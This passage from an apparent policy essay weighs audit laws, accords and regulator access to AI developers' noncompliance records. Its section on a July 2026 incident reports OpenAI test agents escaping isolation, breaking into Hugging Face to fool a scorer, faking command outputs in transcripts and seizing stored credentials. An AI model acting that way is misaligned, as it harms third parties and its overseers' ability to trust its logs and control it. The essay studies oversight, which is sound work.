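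The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Virkkunen has said that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to. According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself. But these resources mostly add expertise about models, and judging whether an exception was justified takes people who can read a file and question the company about it.

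The severity of the shortage depends on which records the Office would receive. If each of 5 to 15 companies kept a log like the invented developer's, with about 48 entries a quarter, the Office would receive 960 to 2,880 entries a year, or 24 to 72 for each of the 40 safety staff. The staff have plenty of other work, and checking an entry takes much longer than reading it, but the volume alone is manageable. Monitoring logs can be so large that no plausible number of officials could read them without software. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs to find three break-ins.

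Random sampling, which the Code uses for evaluations, would work less well for deviations. If the nine postponements were among 192 entries for the year, a random draw of ten would include at least one only about 39 percent of the time, and a single ten-day delay looks harmless. The AI Office would probably do better to request each company's Framework assessment, sort the deviations by subject, and demand the original entries wherever a problem recurs. An official could then find the nine postponements in a few minutes, provided the company had listed them separately.

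## Independent audits: the Illinois law and voluntary compliance reviews

An auditor can read a developer's raw records on site and share only an opinion about them. Directors, officials and the public then get an outsider's judgment without seeing the names and security details in the records, and management doesn't choose which entries the auditor reads. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden.

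### Who must have an audit, and when

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines as California does in SB 53, by computing power and by revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

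The duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins on the same day in 2028, but the act doesn't delay other duties that the audit covers, such as publishing reports on new models. An auditor who started work that week could assess the developer's compliance with those other duties, but would have almost no evidence of whether it followed its framework. The act doesn't specify what period an audit must cover, so the first report on a full year of compliance with the framework may not appear until 2029.

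The audit covers only one section of the act, which includes the duties to follow the framework, publish reports on new models and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. Illinois also copied California's rule that developers must share employees' anonymous disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, but put it in a different section, so auditors don't have to check whether companies obey it. This seems a missed opportunity, because an auditor could compare the original disclosures with whatever digest the directors received, which the employees who made the disclosures can't do.

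### What the auditor sees and reports

A developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. Legislators didn't mention logs of deviations, but an auditor could hardly report on deviations without reading such a log. If a company withheld its log, the auditor could disclose that in the report, which must describe the information reviewed.

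The developer may control how the auditor reads the material. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid the auditor to copy or remove records, or even to take notes. These restrictions protect sensitive records but make the audit harder to check. Financial auditors keep working papers so that someone else can retrace how they reached a conclusion. An auditor who can't take notes can't keep such papers, and would struggle to meet the act's requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

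The report must include:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given the senior people responsible enough authority
- the audit's method, the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they had.

The lead auditor has to sign it.

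"Material" is a threshold, much like Anthropic's "noteworthy", but here an outsider applies it. In the invented quarter, an auditor who read the log might write something like this:

> The framework requires a test of the biological weapons filter every quarter. The team did not run it in the third quarter. One manager approved nine extensions in a row, and the company sets no limit on extensions. We recommend that a second executive approve any extension after the first.

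That passage contains no log entries or names, but a director would learn more from it than from management's summary of three other cases. A less attentive auditor might see nine short, approved delays and leave them all out.

The developer gets the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It generally has to describe and justify each redaction. A company could reasonably argue that revealing that a biological weapons filter was untested would endanger the public until the filter had been tested.

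State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions, so officials seem to have no right to read more than the public does. However, the act also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected some of these documents to reach the state, perhaps through an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

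The audit provisions don't mention the board of directors. Sensible directors would ask for the full report, but the act doesn't require management to give it to them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor who reports a material deviation may therefore give the state grounds to sue the auditor's client. This makes the report matter more, but it also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

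### From a log to an opinion

The hypothetical developer's log has about 48 entries a quarter, or 192 a year, so an auditor could read them all. If monitoring software filled the log, it could have many thousands of entries. The auditor would then check a random sample of them against the evidence and use the results to estimate how reliable the whole log is.

Suppose staff have wrongly closed 5 percent of the entries, marking a problem as fixed when nobody had fixed it. Each randomly chosen entry then has a 95 percent chance of being sound. The chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one wrongly closed entry is:

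1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

So the auditor finds at least one wrongly closed entry about 95 percent of the time. The odds are nearly the same for any large log and slightly better for a small one. If staff had wrongly closed 10 of the 192 entries, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 98 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if all 60 sampled entries are sound, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that staff wrongly closed fewer than 5 percent of the log. A sample of that size can easily miss rarer faults. If staff had wrongly closed only 1 percent of a large log, a sample of 60 would more often than not include none of those entries, and the auditor would need to read about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. A careful auditor would therefore read all the entries that look serious and sample the rest.

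An auditor checks an entry by tracing it to other records. For the July 12 extension, which the team justified by saying that two testers were on leave, the auditor could look at the leave records, find the manager's approval, check whether the framework lets that manager postpone the test, and ask for the test results. A sample of 60 from the year's 192 entries would include at least two of the nine extensions about 83 percent of the time. If two entries postpone the same test with the same manager's approval, the auditor should search for more.

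An auditor can't find unlogged deviations by sampling more of the log. To look for those, the auditor needs a separate list of the models in use or the tests the framework requires, and can then check that each has the required record. This could have caught Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, if the auditor had a complete list of live tests. It might not have caught the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the fault had switched off logging and Anthropic hadn't treated those platforms as a source of risk, so it might have left them off any list it gave an auditor.

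### Where audits remain optional

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. It is unclear whether the department could use it to require audits. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a statement that legislators want more transparency, but a company could object that they chose not to require audits themselves.

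The two laws on AI auditors that California adopted in September 2026 regulate the auditors but do not require developers to hire them. CIO Dive notes that companies could already commission independent testing. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Under an express provision of the chaptered text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), no developer has to engage one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

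AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" AI audits, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines covered audits as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a review of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count as a covered audit.

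Neither California law clearly requires that an auditor's findings about a deviation be sent to the state. Under AB 1405, the auditor reports to the company it audited. Under SB 813, a designated organization reports yearly to the agency and the Legislature, but on its own methods, funding and governance. A developer might still want an audit for its legal defense. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

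The federal government has also chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

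The companies also agree to designate an independent committee of directors. The committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the teams running the controls and the internal and external auditors, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It must also make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. The accord is stronger than the Illinois law on reporting to directors, because they receive the outside auditor's reports without having to ask management.

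In most other respects it is much weaker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The external auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which differs from assessing whether the company has kept its promises. For example, a filter test could meet that standard even if managers are allowed to postpone it indefinitely.

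Basu's Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes part of the accord as companies policing themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. Illinois lets developers comply with a designated federal standard instead of its own act only if that standard requires substantially equivalent audits, and the accord almost certainly doesn't qualify.

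| Arrangement | Who must have an audit | What the auditor may see | What the auditor assesses | Who receives the findings | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | All materials reasonably necessary | Compliance, material deviations and internal controls | The developer, with redacted copies for the state and the public | January 1, 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit duty | No audit duty | No audit duty | No audit duty |
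| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | No right of access in SB 813 | Controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company | Designation criteria by 2028, registration from 2029 |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Not specified | Whether controls operate as intended | A committee of the board | No date |

### Procedure and substance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and the way a company carries it out are good enough for the risks. METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report was closer to an adequacy review.

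Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, have both promised a narrow kind of compliance review, according to Homewood and colleagues. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the "main procedural commitments" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Under version 3.4 of the policy, a reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, whether the board received an update every quarter, and whether at least 200 employees could read the unredacted report. Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers that a reviewer should be able to find in dated records.

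Restricting the review to procedure would exclude some serious problems. Two of the four shortfalls Anthropic found in 2024, the late evaluations and the test it changed without amending the policy, are plainly procedural. The other two, the weak methods for drawing out a model's abilities and the missing safety margin, concern the quality of the testing, so a reviewer might reasonably leave them out. In the hypothetical quarter, the reviewer could report that the team never ran the filter test, but would have no mandate to find out whether the filter worked.

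It would be more valuable for the reviewer to compare the board's quarterly updates with the staff reports behind them. Directors see only the updates unless they ask for more. The reviewer, as an outsider, could tell them whether management had described the complaints fairly, without showing them any complaint that might identify its author. But the policy doesn't specify which records the reviewer may see, who receives the result, or whether Anthropic will publish it. Reviewers of Risk Reports must meet independence rules and be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but those rules don't expressly apply to this reviewer.

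Homewood and colleagues separate three choices in designing a review: who conducts it, what information the reviewer uses, and what the company discloses afterwards. The cheapest review relies on documents that the company selects. A stronger one lets the reviewer search the log and interview the people who wrote the entries. This would help with the hypothetical quarter, since "test data not ready" explains very little. The company might announce only that a review took place, publish the findings, or publish the whole report with redactions, as Illinois requires.

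They also ask how noncompliance should affect development and deployment. None of the arrangements in the United States requires a developer to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. Under the Illinois act, a developer could launch its next model the day after receiving a report of nine missed test dates, although the Attorney General might later seek a penalty.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley sends to the auditor

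American companies that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission have lived with a related rule for more than two decades. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report. Among other things, they certify that they have told both the outside auditor and the board's audit committee about:

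- all significant deficiencies in the internal controls over financial reporting
- any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or other employees with a significant role in those controls.

The executives give this information directly to both the auditor and the directors, so neither has to rely on the other to pass it on. The executives also personally certify that they have disclosed it. In Illinois, the auditor has to assess an AI developer's controls, but no executive has to certify that they have disclosed the weak ones.

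Section 302 is also useful because it counts deficiencies, which are faults in controls, such as a rule that lets one manager postpone a required test indefinitely. The nine extensions in the invented log would amount to a single, fairly obvious deficiency. Directors could learn of it without reading the log, but not from a total of 48 entries or a selection of three cases.

The fraud clause covers fraud of any size, because even a small fraud matters if the people who run the controls commit it. Nobody in the hypothetical quarter committed fraud, but an AI law could similarly require a developer to tell its auditor and board about any deviation approved by the person responsible for the safeguard. The developer would then have to report the extensions to directors because of who had signed them, however minor each one looked.

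Under Section 302, management still decides first whether a deficiency is significant. An executive who thought the postponements were harmless could honestly certify that there was nothing to disclose. The outside auditor's own testing is a check on that judgment.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

The obvious objection to audits is that the auditor depends on the company it judges. Before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other work for the company than from auditing it. AI auditors may be even more dependent because there are so few large developers, and losing one client could cost an audit firm much of its business. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for external review of Risk Reports.

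Much of the relevant expertise belongs to organizations that already work with developers or might want to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices, lists contributors from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, among many others. Such organizations know a great deal about testing, but some could gain from a larger market for audits. The paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

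The simplest remedy is to regulate how companies pay auditors. Illinois forbids a developer to make an auditor's fee depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on fees and allows payment at reasonable market rates. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they do little to stop an auditor from softening a finding in the hope of being hired again next year. The Illinois act also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after an unwelcome report.

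AB 1405 adds some outside oversight of auditors. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The law also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the enacted version, as reproduced by CalMatters, mentions only a ban during the audit. If the ban ends with the audit, an auditor might be lenient with a company that seemed likely to offer a job later.

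Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports address financial and personal ties more directly. The company says it will choose reviewers with reasons to be candid, such as having revenue and a reputation that don't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The people conducting the review can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. This is a good standard, but the company can revise it, and it may be hard to meet in a field where many specialists know one another.

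Changing who hires the auditor would probably do more than any rule about fees. Sarbanes-Oxley made the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, which took that power away from the executives under scrutiny. The Illinois law leaves the choice to "the developer", which could mean the head of safeguards. The board committee described in the White House accord would be a natural body to choose the auditor. The signatories agreed that this committee would oversee the external auditor and receive its reports, but they didn't say who would hire or pay the auditor.

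A state could go further and assign the auditors itself. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act. It could collect audit fees the same way and pay auditors from the pool. An auditor would then have no reason to please the company. But the state would need enough expertise to pick competent auditors, and developers would object to giving people they hadn't chosen access to systems that hold model weights.

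Publication also helps, because an auditor who signs a public report has a reputation to protect. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic after Anthropic gave it non-public material, so access by invitation doesn't always lead to approval. But Anthropic chose to invite that criticism, and a company that expected a bad report could look for a more lenient reviewer. Frequency also matters, because an auditor who visits once a year might not read about the July postponements until the following spring, whereas evaluators embedded in the company could ask about them in August.

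## OpenAI after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach: outsiders reading raw logs

OpenAI let three outside researchers read the raw logs of its AI agents in the summer of 2026, after some of those agents attacked Hugging Face. The researchers learned a great deal about the agents' actions, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover staff conduct, which is the subject of noncompliance records.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. During the testing, agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on the test.

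### What the investigators could read

The three investigators are Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms of access in unusual detail. On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions and their behavior, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed.

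The investigators worked mainly from a copy of an improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

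The outsiders could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. They also could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. The outsiders spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at July 7 to July 13. The agreed period began earlier, on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later.

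OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and their picture of the attack changed each time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, then about 285 | Too little time and too many doubts about the data for confident conclusions |
| August 5 to 6 | About 285 | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
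| August 15 to 16 | About 1,300 | The transcripts covered the vast majority of the activity, and agents had falsified parts of some of them |

OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To check this selection, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

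The investigators had already asked for broader data on August 3, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the data they had, saying a fuller set would take much longer to put together. After the second check, it supplied transcripts for every agent that a simple search could connect to the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and they believe they found the source of six more.

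The 285 transcripts were raw records, but someone at OpenAI had selected them, so the set could leave things out, as a summary can. Most of the attack was missing, though this could have happened without anyone hiding anything. The investigators discovered the gap by comparing the transcripts with the message board, which gave them an independent list.

### Letting a model do the reading

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, then checked a small number of passages by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the second model in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the activity.

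The reading agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worry that the model sided with the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

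The raw logs were too long for people to read in full, so they mostly read summaries written by a model whose developer was under investigation. A log of deviations like the invented developer's is short enough for people to read themselves.

### Who controlled the published report

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark each redaction. They state at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

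The private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed context about how it had trained and used the main model.

OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI took five days to return the August 7 draft and three to return the August 21 draft. The terms Wijk and colleagues describe include no deadline for OpenAI's redactions, so a less cooperative company could have delayed publication. The report came out on August 26, four weeks after the agreement and on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

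The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. I find this admission more informative about the limits of invited access than the redactions, because readers can see where most of the redactions are.

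Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that the report shouldn't be called independent when OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. Another thought it was limited but much better than having only the company's version. The second view seems right about the agents' behavior, where the investigators had enough data to contradict OpenAI, but less so about OpenAI's own conduct.

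### Records of the agents and records of the company

OpenAI's technical report is the main public source on how its staff handled the warnings before the attack:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
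- On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

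OpenAI also says that when it made the repairs in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Its responders had identified the board on June 27, but for more than a week that information did not reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off.

The file might show why on-call staff let the test continue, whether they consulted anyone senior, and who had heard about the sightings in May, none of which OpenAI's report explains. The report also doesn't quote the rules that staff were supposed to follow, so an outsider can't tell whether letting the test run broke them or was a poor decision that they allowed.

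Wijk and colleagues could not find this out. Both alerts fell within their agreed period, but none of the seven questions was about OpenAI's staff. In a summary posted under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators may have heard about the alerts in interviews, but the two datasets they describe record what agents did, not what managers approved.

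CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, probably saw more of OpenAI's security records. In an update on July 29, OpenAI (2026) said CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. But OpenAI retained the firm to assist its lawyers, and companies can often keep such work confidential. OpenAI's report mentions CrowdStrike's help but does not include the firm's findings. OpenAI also says that its board's Safety and Security Committee has had oversight of the investigation and repairs, but does not say which records the committee read.

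### Where the accounts agree and differ

Both reports attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and trace the trouble to test tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI and the investigators differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up the board, but held back because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

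The remedy depends on why the agents broke in. If they were after solutions, a company could give agents less reason to break in by keeping answer keys off the internet. That would not remove the motive for agents that already had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer.

The reports also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the records of agents' actions, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their set, in which an agent had faked a command's output. These were small, obvious tests, and the investigators found no case of an agent successfully rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

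Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators, or if OpenAI had a narrower kind of manipulation in mind. Neither report settles the matter. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The question matters because an agent that can falsify its own transcript can mislead both a scorer and an auditor who relies on raw logs.

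The outside investigators gave figures on scale that OpenAI's report leaves out. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

OpenAI also described events that the outsiders could not examine. It found that cheating had increased during training and that agents had sometimes earned rewards for it. It also disclosed that on July 19, after the period the investigators studied, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

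OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This reassuring claim may well be true, but it particularly needs an outside check. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigators' scope, so the public has only OpenAI's word for it.

### When Hugging Face found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 they told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

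Most of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection, and it acted quickly after that. The deadlines in California's law and the EU Code don't cover the earlier period because they start only once the company knows. A company that overlooks its own alerts can therefore take longer to notify a victim without missing a deadline.

To enforce such a deadline, a regulator has to establish when the company knew. A public report gives the company's version of that date. With the original alerts and the notes staff made at the time, the regulator could check it. For example, OpenAI says that on May 26 agents used the exposed credentials of six Hugging Face users, in activity it has not connected to the July attack. It doesn't say when its staff first understood this, or whether they told Hugging Face at the time.

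The victim of a breach needs much less information than a regulator does. Hugging Face had little use for 1,300 transcripts in the first hours, but a message listing the credentials the agents held would have let it shut them out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period instead of arriving after an incident. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The companies have since interpreted the idea quite differently.

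Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Their access could include noncompliance records, though ordinary employees can't necessarily read those. Anthropic acknowledges there are no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding.

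On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access depends on what each assessment needs, and can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

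Apollo's agreement is the most relevant to noncompliance. A team of six will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. For the first stage, OpenAI says it will provide records of interventions in training and of behavior that its monitoring systems have flagged. These records are closer to noncompliance records than anything the Hugging Face investigators describe receiving, because they can show what staff did after a warning.

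Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer had told an evaluator in early July that on-call staff had seen the message board and let the test continue. Without an attestation, the evaluator could publish that only after establishing it another way, for example from the incident file. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule is a decent guard against rumor, but it makes access to the original file much more valuable.

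A public report is also a slow way to deal with an urgent problem. An evaluator who found a dangerous test still running would do better to go straight to the board's safety committee or a regulator, and a good agreement would explicitly give evaluators the right to do so.

### The case for standing access

An evaluator already at OpenAI on June 27 could have asked why the test was still running. Wijk and colleagues arrived nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, when they could only try to explain what had happened. They also spent much of their time learning how OpenAI had assembled its data, which a resident evaluator would need to learn only once.

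The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct those timestamps in the time available. Resets of the test environment had also erased small parts of many transcripts. An outsider involved earlier could have asked OpenAI to keep better records.

Standing access can also reduce a company's control over which events outsiders examine. In July, METR proposed that developers systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers conduct those investigations or at least review them. A resident evaluator who could read the whole log could also question which cases the company had not classed as serious.

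Evaluators may be better able to judge such records than to predict how a model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Whether staff stopped a test after an alert is an easier question with a definite answer.

### Security, confidentiality and capture

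Letting outsiders read raw logs is a security risk, because logs of an attack can contain working methods and stolen credentials, and ordinary training records contain trade secrets. But the Hugging Face investigation suggests that companies can manage this risk. OpenAI let the investigators read unredacted chains of thought on its premises and mainly restricted what they could publish. A developer that allows this for transcripts would struggle to argue that its much more routine exception log is too sensitive for the same people to read.

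In the weeks after the September pledges, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterization and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

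Evaluators depend on staff to tell them which of many files are worth opening. If employees are unsure what they may say, an evaluator with generous access can still miss the important record. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help both evaluators and the company, which has a fair interest in controlling who removes confidential material.

Capture, where evaluators become too close to a company to judge it candidly, may be the hardest problem to fix. Accenture ran a joint business group with Anthropic before its appointment, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that standard.

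Nonprofits have fewer commercial ties but much less money. Anthropic is discussing pilots with some nonprofits that would use their own funds. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the logs. Its investigators valued that use at roughly $400,000 for six days' work.

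## Nuclear plants, drug and device makers, and airlines: three rules on regulator access

American regulators of nuclear plants, drug and device makers, and airlines differ on how much of a company's own record of its mistakes an official should read. Inspectors at nuclear plants can read all of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not read companies' internal audits in routine inspections, so that auditors will write frankly, though it ended a similar exemption for medical devices in February 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gets reports and flight data from airlines by promising not to punish people over most of what it learns.

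### Nuclear inspectors read every entry

Every US nuclear plant has a corrective action program, in which staff log problems such as a corroded pipe or a skipped procedure and track the fixes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at the plants. Under NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, inspectors should screen each item that enters the plant's problem records, either by reading the entries or by attending the meetings where managers review them. An inspector who needs more than about half an hour for one issue should switch to a formal inspection. At a site with one reactor, the agency budgets 754 hours a year for this screening and the inspectors' other routine rounds, such as plant tours and control room checks.

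Formal inspections follow NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), Inspection Procedure 71152, which took effect on September 1. Inspectors pick a sample of problems and examine how the plant evaluated and fixed them. The table compares the current budget for a one-reactor site with the one in NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2023), which applied from January 2024.

| Review | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
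|---|---|---|
| Search for trends | Twice a year, 16 to 24 hours | Twice a year, 20 to 24 hours |
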